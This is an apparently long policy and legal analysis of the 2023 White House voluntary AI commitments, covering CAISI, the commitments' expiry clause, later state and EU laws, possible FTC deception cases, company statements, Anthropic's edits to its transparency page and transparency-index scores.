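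Members of both parties want to write CAISI into law. Four senators introduced a bill to do so in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a separate bill from Obernolte that would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. Neither bill appears to have become law. Until one does, a commerce secretary can rewrite CAISI's tasks as easily as Lutnick did in 2025.

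### A new name or a new purpose?

People disagreed from the start about how much the 2025 renaming meant. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed it. Its president, Brad Carson, saw a continuation of "the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Four months earlier, Carson had called the threatened staff cuts "a gift to China", so he had reason to be relieved that the institute still existed. He also warned that it needed enough resources and authority.

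In an opinion piece written at Harvard, Paulo Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a real change of purpose, away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability and towards a vision that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

Carson was mostly right about the testing. CAISI kept AISI's voluntary agreements and British partner, and continued to examine models before release. It then signed up more companies and gained the option of classified testing. These steps make it unlikely that the administration meant the new name as a cover for ending the tests.

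Carvao has the stronger argument about the institute's purpose. The department removed safety from the institute's stated aims, narrowed the range of risks it covers and gave it the job of resisting foreign regulation. His point about public accountability looks better now than when he made it, because CAISI was still publishing assessments in 2025. But his prediction that speed would come above all else has held up less well, because in 2026 the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's.

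National security explains the later changes better than innovation does, because it gave officials a reason both to want more testing and to keep the results secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that this approach overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Those risks are similar to the societal harms the companies promised to look for in 2023.

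A government body therefore still does the independent testing that the companies promised, at least for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. But since June 2026 the public has had to rely mainly on the companies for the results.

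## Whether the 2023 promises are still formally in force

In the White House's July 2023 text of the commitments, the companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until "regulations covering substantially the same ...". The White House repeated this sentence word for word in the September 2023 version, but changed the rule on which models the promises cover.

Under this expiry clause, the promises end when new rules arrive, regardless of the date or who is in office. Biden's departure therefore could not end them, and neither could Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, which only removed rules. Biden's signing of that order does not seem to have ended them either, since his White House added Apple to the signatories nine months later.

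### How much the wording leaves open

"Intend" is weaker than "will", so a company could claim that it described its plans honestly in 2023 and changed them later. "Regulations" could mean only agency rules or any binding law, and the text does not specify which government has to make them. "Substantially the same issues" refers to subjects, not duties, so on a literal reading a law could end a promise while requiring much less of the company.

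The phrase "come into force" is clearer, because a law does not count until it takes effect. Colorado's 2024 act on AI discrimination never took effect. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

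The drafters also wrote the clause for all eight promises together. They did not explain what happens if regulations cover only some of them.

### Three later laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report serious incidents to the state (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

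New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow similar frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act close to California's law. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, while the RAISE Act targets catastrophic harm.

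The European Union's AI Act is broader. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lists all five dangers from the first of the 2023 promises in very similar words, including harmful bias and models that copy themselves.

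| 2023 commitment | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results; nothing on bias | Much the same | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
| 2. Sharing information on dangers | Incident reports to the state; nothing between companies | Much the same | Incident reports to regulators; nothing between companies |
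| 3. Protecting model weights | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Much the same | Cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | None | None | None |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | None | None | Covers images, video, sound and text |
| 6. Public reports on new models | A report with each new frontier model, but no discussion of fairness | Much the same | Detailed documents go to regulators and business customers; the public gets a summary of the training data |
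| 7. Research on societal risks | None | None | No duty to do research, though the Act restricts some discriminatory uses |
| 8. AI for large problems | None for companies; the state plans a public computing cluster | None | None |

Five of the eight promises have a counterpart in at least one of these laws. California also addresses the promise on marking content in a separate law, SB 942, which the legislature delayed until August 2026. Like the promise, SB 942 covers pictures, video and sound but not text, and it requires large providers to offer a tool for checking whether content came from their systems.

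A law that covers the same issue as a promise may not cover the company that made the promise. A signatory that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under SB 53's rules for frontier developers, yet its next model could easily fall under the September 2023 promises. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

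### Whether state and foreign laws count

The White House's explanations suggest that the drafters had federal rules in mind. In the preface to the July text, the administration promised executive action and bipartisan legislation at home, and mentioned other countries separately, as partners in an international code of conduct. When it announced the second group of companies in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Coming from a federal administration, that phrase most naturally refers to federal action.

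The expiry clause does not contain the word "federal", and it describes the companies' own intention. A company that must publish a safety framework under California law could therefore reasonably consider itself regulated on that issue, particularly since it will publish the same document everywhere.

It probably matters little that SB 53 is a statute, although American lawyers often use "regulations" for the rules that agencies make under statutes. The preface refers to "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" without separating them. If the narrower meaning applies, New York may come closer to meeting the condition, because the RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU AI Act is a "regulation" in European law.

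### Expired, in force, or expired in part

A company that wanted to treat the promises as expired would start with the EU AI Act, because it is binding, is in force and covers all five dangers in the red-teaming promise. The largest signatories have to comply with it because they sell in Europe. The Act and SB 53 together cover the subjects that mattered most in 2023: testing, security, marking content and public reporting. The company could add that "substantially" does not mean "entirely" and that the signatories accepted the promises as a stopgap. But this argument depends on a loose reading of "substantially", because none of the three laws requires the promised bug bounties, research on discrimination, or work on climate change and cancer.

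The simpler case is that the promises remain in force, because Congress has passed no law that covers substantially the same issues. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", and the Trump administration has spent much of 2026 asking Congress to create one. Newsom and the administration disagree about much of AI regulation, but neither believes that a national framework already exists.

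Anthropic's practice loosely fits this reading. The company has one framework for complying with SB 53 and other legal requirements, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still calls "our voluntary safety policy" on its July 2026 transparency page. It evidently doesn't think a new law automatically replaces a voluntary promise on the same subject. But that policy is not one of the 2023 commitments, so the company could treat those differently.

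Another possible reading is that each promise expires when regulation covers its issue. A large developer's promise to test for catastrophic risks may then already have been replaced by law, while its promise on bug bounties remains in force. This seems a sensible way to apply a clause about "issues", and it keeps the promise on bug bounties from depending on a law about watermarks. But the text provides no procedure for it, and each company would be left with a different set of promises.

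The promises are probably all still in force. The drafters most likely had federal rules in mind when they wrote "regulations", and even a broad reading of the word leaves three promises with no matching regulation. For the largest companies, it is also reasonable to argue that some of the promises have expired.

The difference between these two readings matters most for promises that the law covers only in part. A company is still committed to discussing fairness and bias in its public reports if the 2023 promise survives, but not if SB 53 has replaced it, because California does not require that discussion. The difference matters much less for catastrophic risks, because the largest developers now have to report on those anyway.

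### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

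In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. Its framework would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026) reported. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate AI development.

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that interprets existing federal law as overriding some state AI laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains in *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* that a policy statement cannot create new power to override state law. The administration would have to convince a court that the FTC Act, which contains only a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, has always had that effect.

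None of these steps has repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, and the original version would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

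The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, will be the best candidate yet for the regulations that end the promises under the expiry clause, though it would not cover bounties, watermarks or research on discrimination. If Congress instead blocks state laws and puts little in their place, there will be a stronger case that the promises are still in force, because fewer regulations will remain that could have ended them.

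The clause would be harder to apply to a temporary law. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, from June, contained transparency and audit duties that would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The 2023 text does not specify whether the promises would revive when such a law lapsed.

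### When a broken promise becomes deception

The commitments have no penalty of their own, but breaking one could still violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. DWT warned of this in the week of the first signing, because the FTC had previously taken the view that a company's failure to keep a public promise could be deceptive.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). "Material" means that it could affect a consumer's choices, such as which chatbot to pay for. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

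*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published four days after the first signing, makes the most detailed argument for applying this test to the promises. Senior officials from each company had affirmed the promises at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary principles, including the Safe Harbor programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The agency judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording does not necessarily protect a company.

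This argument is strongest for the more specific promises, such as those on testing and public reports. The promise to protect model weights is also fairly specific, but it matters less directly to someone choosing a chatbot, so the FTC might struggle to show that breaking it was material.

The Safe Harbor comparison is also imperfect, because a company that falsely claims to belong to a programme misstates a present fact, while the signatories of the 2023 commitments mostly described what they would do later. The FTC would need to show that a signatory never intended to keep its promise, or that it still presented the promise as current after it had stopped keeping it.

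A company in this position would have several defences:

- the model was outside the scope of its version of the text;
- a later regulation had ended the promise, under the expiry clause;
- the promise was a statement of public policy and not advertising.

The last defence would rely on the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than speech that proposes a sale. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) raised a similar objection to the FTC's July proposal. A pledge at the White House may well count as political speech, but a company that repeats it on a page meant to reassure customers has a weaker defence.

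A company that advertised a promise in 2024 while already breaking it does not escape liability for that claim by removing the page in 2025. The original texts also remain available in the Biden White House's online archive. Deletion does make it harder to argue that the company is still deceiving people, which can affect where the FTC brings its case. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the provision the FTC normally uses to sue directly in federal court applies only when a company is breaking the law or is about to. For past conduct, the FTC can still use its own administrative process, which is usually slower.

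### Who would bring the case

The FTC kept this authority after the change of administration, but its leaders now have different priorities. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force. Any case over a broken promise to Biden would therefore depend on officials who work closely with Trump.

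Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the agency still pursues companies that make concrete false claims about what their AI products can do, but is unwilling to restrict a tool merely because someone might misuse it. These priorities would probably cover a company that falsely claimed to have completed a particular safety test, but not one that failed to do enough research on discrimination.

The July proposal would target a different kind of deception, in which companies secretly steer their systems towards goals such as an "ideological agenda" when users expect accuracy, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026). The FTC under Biden might have asked whether a company had done enough to reduce harmful bias, as it had promised, while under Trump it could ask whether the same work made the company's answers less accurate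 without users' knowledge. A public promise to reduce bias might even help the company, as evidence that it had not hidden the goal.

State attorneys general can act without the FTC, because they have very similar consumer protection laws and don't answer to the president. On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Kansas, sued OpenAI separately. They claim it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). California also has a more specific law, SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

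### The FTC inquiry of 2026

On 30 September 2026, a day after six companies signed the 2026 accord, which Trump called "morally" binding, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that a senior FTC official told ABC News the agency was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

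In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for some of their marketing materials. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

The request for marketing materials is the part of the inquiry most relevant to the 2023 commitments, because a deception case begins with what a company told the public. The FTC could find a broken safety promise by comparing those claims with the companies' internal records, even if it never set out to enforce the commitments. But the safety incidents of 2026 give it more recent conduct to investigate, and news accounts of the inquiry do not mention the 2023 commitments. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,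 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when the inquiry became public.

No federal or state case appears to have relied on the 2023 commitments so far. The eight states' lawsuits come closest, but Mint reports claims about how OpenAI promoted ChatGPT and does not mention the company's promises to the White House.

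## What the companies said, and what they removed from their websites

After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they planned to keep the 2023 commitments. Biden was still president and his executive order was still in force, so the question was about what the companies would do after he left office. FedScoop did not report that any company planned to abandon the commitments, but only three companies directly addressed them in their answers.

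| Company | Answer to FedScoop |
|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Its commitments remain |
| Scale AI | It intends to follow through on the commitments |
| Nvidia | Its position on the commitments has not changed |
| OpenAI | It will work with Trump's administration, as it did with Biden's |
| Amazon | It will keep working with policymakers on responsible and secure AI |
| IBM | AI should be transparent and explainable, without burdensome regulation |
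| Salesforce | It will innovate while creating guardrails for trustworthy AI |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | Declined to comment |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI | No answer reported |

Scale AI's answer was the clearest. The company, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, had released a language model for military use the week before. Its spokesperson promised in one statement to keep the commitments and said the company looked forward to working with the Trump administration, so Scale evidently saw no conflict between the two. Nvidia's answer was less definite because its meaning depends on the company's earlier position. Since Nvidia had signed the commitments, the answer most naturally means that it still stood by them.

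OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce did not mention the commitments in the remarks that FedScoop reported. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to two tweets in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and wrote that America had to keep its lead in developing AI "with democratic values". IBM came closest to a complaint when it gave mandatory third-party audits as an example of burdensome regulation. The first of the 2023 promises involves independent experts in red-teaming, but a company can keep that promise and still object to a law requiring audits.

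OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, whose models the July 2023 text gave as examples of the frontier, did not tell FedScoop that they stood by the promises. This is only weak evidence of a retreat, because a company about to deal with a new president has a reason to stay quiet about its promises to the last one, whether or not it means to keep them.

### What the experts expected

Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings told FedScoop it was "safe to say" that Trump would not honour the commitments in full, although they required little of a president.

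She predicted that ethics, bias mitigation and accountability would not be "top of mind" for the new administration. She was right about bias, since by July 2025 federal policy used the word mainly to mean political slant. She also expected an intense focus on competition with China, and two of the six tasks the Commerce Department later gave CAISI concerned foreign AI systems.

Turner Lee added that Trump's team already seemed to be allied with certain companies, so others might not be "invited or asked to return to the table". The 2026 accord has six signatories, including xAI, which was not among the sixteen companies that made promises to Biden. At least eleven of those sixteen are therefore not part of the accord. That fits her prediction, but some companies may have declined to join or been left out because their models weren't considered powerful enough.

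Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute expected the administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their work, including what data they train on, how they structure the inputs to their models, and how they have considered discriminatory effects once people use the systems. This has mostly come true in Washington, where the White House even told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. Companies have still faced pressure from California, which Trivedi's prediction didn't cover.

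Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the underlying standards would not change very dramatically, even if the commitments "were to go away as an explicit mechanism". He predicted that companies would keep investing in the same areas. Companies' statements to reporters cannot confirm this, because the prediction is about what they do.

### Fuller answers from Google and Amazon

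In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice began asking signatories what they had done to meet each numbered commitment. It also asked about the AI Elections Accord, a separate set of promises on deceptive election content that companies had made in Munich that February. The Brennan Center (2025) published correspondence that includes detailed replies from two companies that had told FedScoop little or nothing.

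Google replied on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. Its representative went through the White House promises by number and wrote that the company had "continued to build on our work" since its last full update in the autumn of 2023. For the first five promises, Google reported:

- **Red-teaming:** continuing tests of its most advanced models for election misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, a new team for harmful content, and a $10 million fund, set up with other companies and donors, for outside research on AI safety.
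- **Sharing information:** signing the safety commitments that sixteen developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, helping to write industry guidance and a shared safety benchmark, and contributing tools to a federal programme for AI researchers.
- **Protecting model weights:** keeping its models on its own infrastructure under its security framework, and launching a security coalition with other companies in July 2024.
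- **Rewarding outsiders who find flaws:** extending its reward programmes to cover more of its AI products.
- **Marking AI-made content:** extending SynthID, its watermarking tool, from images and audio to video and text.

The last item goes further than Google had promised, because the 2023 commitments did not cover writing. The second item falls short of the promise to share information on dangers. Contributing tools to a research programme is useful, but it doesn't warn governments or competitors about a model's dangerous capabilities. Google may well have given such warnings in private, and if so, it had reasons to leave them out of a letter to a think tank.

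The entry on model weights is similarly weak, because Google mostly described general security programmes rather than limits on who can access the weights. Google did not say in the letter how many employees could copy the weights of an unreleased model.

Amazon's reply is more telling because it came on 28 January, eight days after Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110. The company had missed the 16 January deadline, blaming unexpected staff absences. It acknowledged the White House commitments and wrote that "we continue to invest in AI safety and security in line with those commitments". Its examples included extensive testing of its new Nova models, work with other companies on ways to test whether models would help with weapons or act deceptively, and invisible watermarks in its image and video generators.

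In November, two months earlier, Amazon had told FedScoop only that it would keep collaborating with policymakers. It became more specific about the promises after the change of government, so its vague earlier answer was a poor guide to whether it still accepted them. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions. FedScoop asked companies for their position on an outgoing president's programme just after his party had lost an election, while the Brennan Center asked them to describe their own good work.

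These letters are good evidence of what Google and Amazon were willing to put in writing in January 2025. They are much weaker evidence of what the companies did, because the companies chose the examples. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which grades companies on the elections accord, has the same limitation, because its researchers assumed the companies' written claims were honest and did not check them against outside information.

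### What disappeared from Anthropic's page

Anthropic had refused to tell FedScoop whether it would stick to the commitments, but it kept a public page about its voluntary promises. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reported at the launch that the page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months. An Anthropic archive copy of the page is dated 19 November 2024. If the page launched around then, the 16 months began in July 2023, when Anthropic made its promises at the White House. It would also mean that Anthropic publicized its record on voluntary promises within weeks of declining to discuss the White House ones with FedScoop.

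In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, posted on X that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from the page. The group tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower, which it describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The source for the posts is People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). According to the article, the missing material included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. These correspond to the second and seventh of the eight promises. Anthropic had also renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub".

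Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to the posts, "This isn't a change in substance." He said the edit had caused some confusion and the company was working on a fix, and added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments."

People of Color in Tech took Clark to mean that the removal was unintentional, but the statement it quotes doesn't quite support that, because he did not explain who had removed the text or why. More importantly, Clark, a founder of the company, ended by stating publicly and without qualification that it still followed the promises, six weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's order. Only Scale AI and Inflection had been as clear when FedScoop asked.

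### The promises that stayed

The Midas Project found that Anthropic had left on the page a different set of promises, the voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse that several companies made to the Biden White House in 2024. The term covers intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent and sexual images of children, whether or not AI produced them. Among other things, the companies promised to keep such material out of their training data and to test their models so that they would not generate it.

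These 2024 promises are separate from the eight made in 2023, which mention protecting children only in general terms. Anthropic's models did not generate images at the time, so its work under the 2024 promises mostly concerned what went into its systems. Anthropic said it compared images uploaded by users with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and reported matches to a national centre for missing children. It was also introducing measures to keep abusive material out of its training data.

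If Anthropic had wanted to hide its links to the Biden administration, it would have had as much reason to remove the 2024 promises as the 2023 ones. A narrower political motive is possible, though what Anthropic left on the page or put back makes it harder to believe. Opposing child abuse images is safe under any president, but research on discrimination had become a target for Trump's allies, so a cautious company might have removed only the promise about that research.

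### Whether the reference came back

The 2023 commitments were back on Anthropic's page by 28 August 2025, seven months into Trump's term. The version published that day ends with a list of eight voluntary pledges, and the fourth is "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI". Anthropic encouraged readers to follow the list's links to the full documents.

It is less clear when the entry returned, or whether it ever left the list. The archive copy dated November 2024 has the same entry in the same place, but at least some of its text is later, because it mentions a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025. The copy also still calls Britain's AI Security Institute the AI Safety Institute, a name it dropped that month. This suggests the copy predates The Midas Project's posts, but web pages often keep old names, so it could also show the page after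 Clark's fix. Or the entry may have been there throughout, and Anthropic may have removed a fuller account of the promises from elsewhere on the page.

Anthropic lists "related commitments" under most of the practices it describes. These are the pledges that each practice helps to fulfil. The table compares three versions of the page.

| | Archive copy, apparently from 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
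|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments in the full list | Yes, fourth of eight | Yes, fourth of eight | Not confirmed |
| Practices linked to the 2023 commitments | None | None | None |
| Practices linked to the 2024 promises on sexual images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum | Described | Described | Described |
| Research on discrimination by AI models | Described | Described | Described, together with political even-handedness |
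| Watermarking | Following technical developments | Following technical developments | Preparing to comply with laws |

Information sharing and research on discrimination, the two subjects that The Midas Project reported missing in March 2025, therefore appear as practices in all three versions. Anthropic still described research on "discriminatory model outputs" in July 2026, when the administration's hostility to such work was well known. By then it had also added research on political even-handedness, which is closer to what the administration means by bias.

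However, Anthropic no longer presents this work as keeping its promises to the White House. It links its information sharing and model reports to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and to two pledges from the Seoul summit. By July 2026 it had also added links to newer pledges, including one from New Delhi. Since the company was maintaining these links, neglect is unlikely to explain the absence of the 2023 commitments.

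Overlap between the pledges may be part of the reason. Anthropic writes on the page that its various pledges have "considerable overlap" in their core requirements, and a practice that satisfies the Hiroshima code will often satisfy the White House text too. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic often links one practice to three or four overlapping pledges. The company also doesn't avoid mentioning the White House, since it credits the 2024 promises on sexual images and links some of its work in schools to an education pledge under Trump.

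The most likely explanation is that Anthropic still accepts the 2023 commitments but finds newer pledges more useful for describing its work. The page links the Seoul commitments to specific practices, but readers who want to know how Anthropic is meeting the 2023 commitments have to read the original text and match each promise to the page themselves.

The change on watermarking is closer to the original intent of the 2023 promises, which the White House described as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". In 2025 Anthropic wrote only that it was exploring watermarking and keeping up with technical developments. In July 2026 it wrote that it was preparing to comply with the applicable laws by their deadlines.

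### What a missing page can prove

If somebody kept a copy of a company's web page, outsiders can usually prove that a deleted passage was there and roughly when it was removed. The deletion alone does not show whether the company has withdrawn a promise. The companies never agreed to display the 2023 commitments, and a signatory that wanted to leave could have announced it. Anthropic said it remained committed to them.

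A deletion is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. A company can remove a promise and continue the work, as Anthropic's descriptions of its own research suggest it did, or leave the promise up for years while neglecting it. Deletion may matter more in a deception case, which depends on a company's public claims.

Anthropic's motive is the hardest thing to establish. The edit came so soon after the revocation that the timing suggests a political motive, but almost everything else suggests a clumsy reorganisation. Anthropic had renamed the page, and MLex's description of 72 promises suggests that the original was more detailed than the later overview by topic. Someone could easily have dropped the White House text by accident during such a change. The 2024 promises to the same White House stayed, Clark quickly promised a fix, and the reference was there by August.

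Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was replying to public criticism from the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, in March 2025. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have restored anything without that criticism. The group was reminding the company of its commitments, which Biden's White House had once promised to do.

This kind of monitoring works only on companies that publish their commitments. Anthropic drew criticism for editing a page it had no obligation to create, and OpenAI could draw the same criticism if it took down the July 2023 text it republished on its website. A signatory that never posted its promises has nothing to delete, so the number of deletions is a poor measure of how many companies have lost interest.

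Archives also have gaps. Anthropic now offers old versions of its page for each half-year since January 2025, which makes large changes easy to find. But if Anthropic removed a passage in March and restored it in May, a single copy from June would not show the change.

The Midas Project complains more broadly that AI companies write their own safety policies and check their own compliance, so they can change a policy when it becomes inconvenient. The 2023 commitments are less vulnerable to this. The government published the text, so Anthropic could remove the promises from its own website without changing what it had promised.

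### Other deletions in early 2025

In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its AI principles. It had made the pledge on its own initiative in 2018. No other document contained the pledge, so deleting it was the same as withdrawing it.

That deletion had nothing to do with the 2023 commitments, though people sometimes mention it together with Anthropic's. None of the eight promises prevents a company from working for the armed forces. The first requires testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is separate from selling AI to the military. Scale AI affirmed the commitments a week after it released its military model.

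People of Color in Tech also reported that several technology companies had removed language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their websites and scaled back their programmes after Trump's election. These programmes are mostly about how a company recruits and treats its staff, while the seventh promise is about discrimination by AI systems. A company could abandon its hiring targets and still test whether its model treats job applicants of different races equally. The two may be connected in practice if the people who would have argued for such tests lose influence inside the company, but the removal of a diversity statement is not evidence that this has happened.

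## Whether the companies' conduct changed

Showing that the change of administration altered the companies' conduct would require measuring that conduct in the same way before and after January 2025. Even a clear difference could have several causes. Companies were competing to release models quickly in 2025, which could also have delayed safety reports. Since January 2026, a developer that publishes a report with a new model may be complying with new laws such as California's SB 53 rather than keeping its 2023 commitments.

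Comparing the signatories with companies that never made the promises is a partial check on why the signatories' conduct changed. If the other companies' conduct changed in the same way, particularly outside the United States, the cause is probably not the federal government's loss of interest in the promises.

### The position at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues give the best account of the companies' conduct before Trump took office. They used only documents that the sixteen signatories had published by 31 December 2024, twenty days before the inauguration, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each of the 30 indicators. A company earned the point if its documents showed that it had done what that part of the promise required. The two researchers agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

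| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Different versions of the paper give the average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The scores in the table work out at 52.5%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points, and only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal weights. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the companies' individual marks.)

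The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made content, but it is inflated because companies that make no pictures or sound received full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company left its weights unguarded.

Wang and colleagues also scored the companies at only one point in time. They have no score from before the first signing, so they cannot show that the promises changed anything, and no score from 2025 or 2026, so they cannot show what happened after Biden left. Public evidence supported only about half of what the companies had promised while Biden was still president, which counts against the idea that the signatories kept their promises until Trump took office.

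### The transparency index before and after

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, is the closest thing to a repeated measurement. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, appeared in December 2025 and had a much lower average score than the second.

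| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Companies that filed their own report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | None; the researchers gathered public information |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 7 |

Between the index's 2024 and 2025 editions, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. All five signed the 2023 commitments in the first round. IBM, which signed in the second, raised its score to 95, the highest in the index's history and ten points above the best score of any company in 2024.

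The overall fall in scores may reflect changes to the questions rather than a retreat under Trump. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and 55 were new. The researchers also made some of the surviving questions harder. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

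The researchers also changed how they collected information. The 2024 edition relied on reports that companies wrote for the index, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Anthropic did not file a report in 2025, so the researchers searched public sources for information about the company. This may explain Anthropic's small loss, but not Meta's or OpenAI's, because both companies filed reports.

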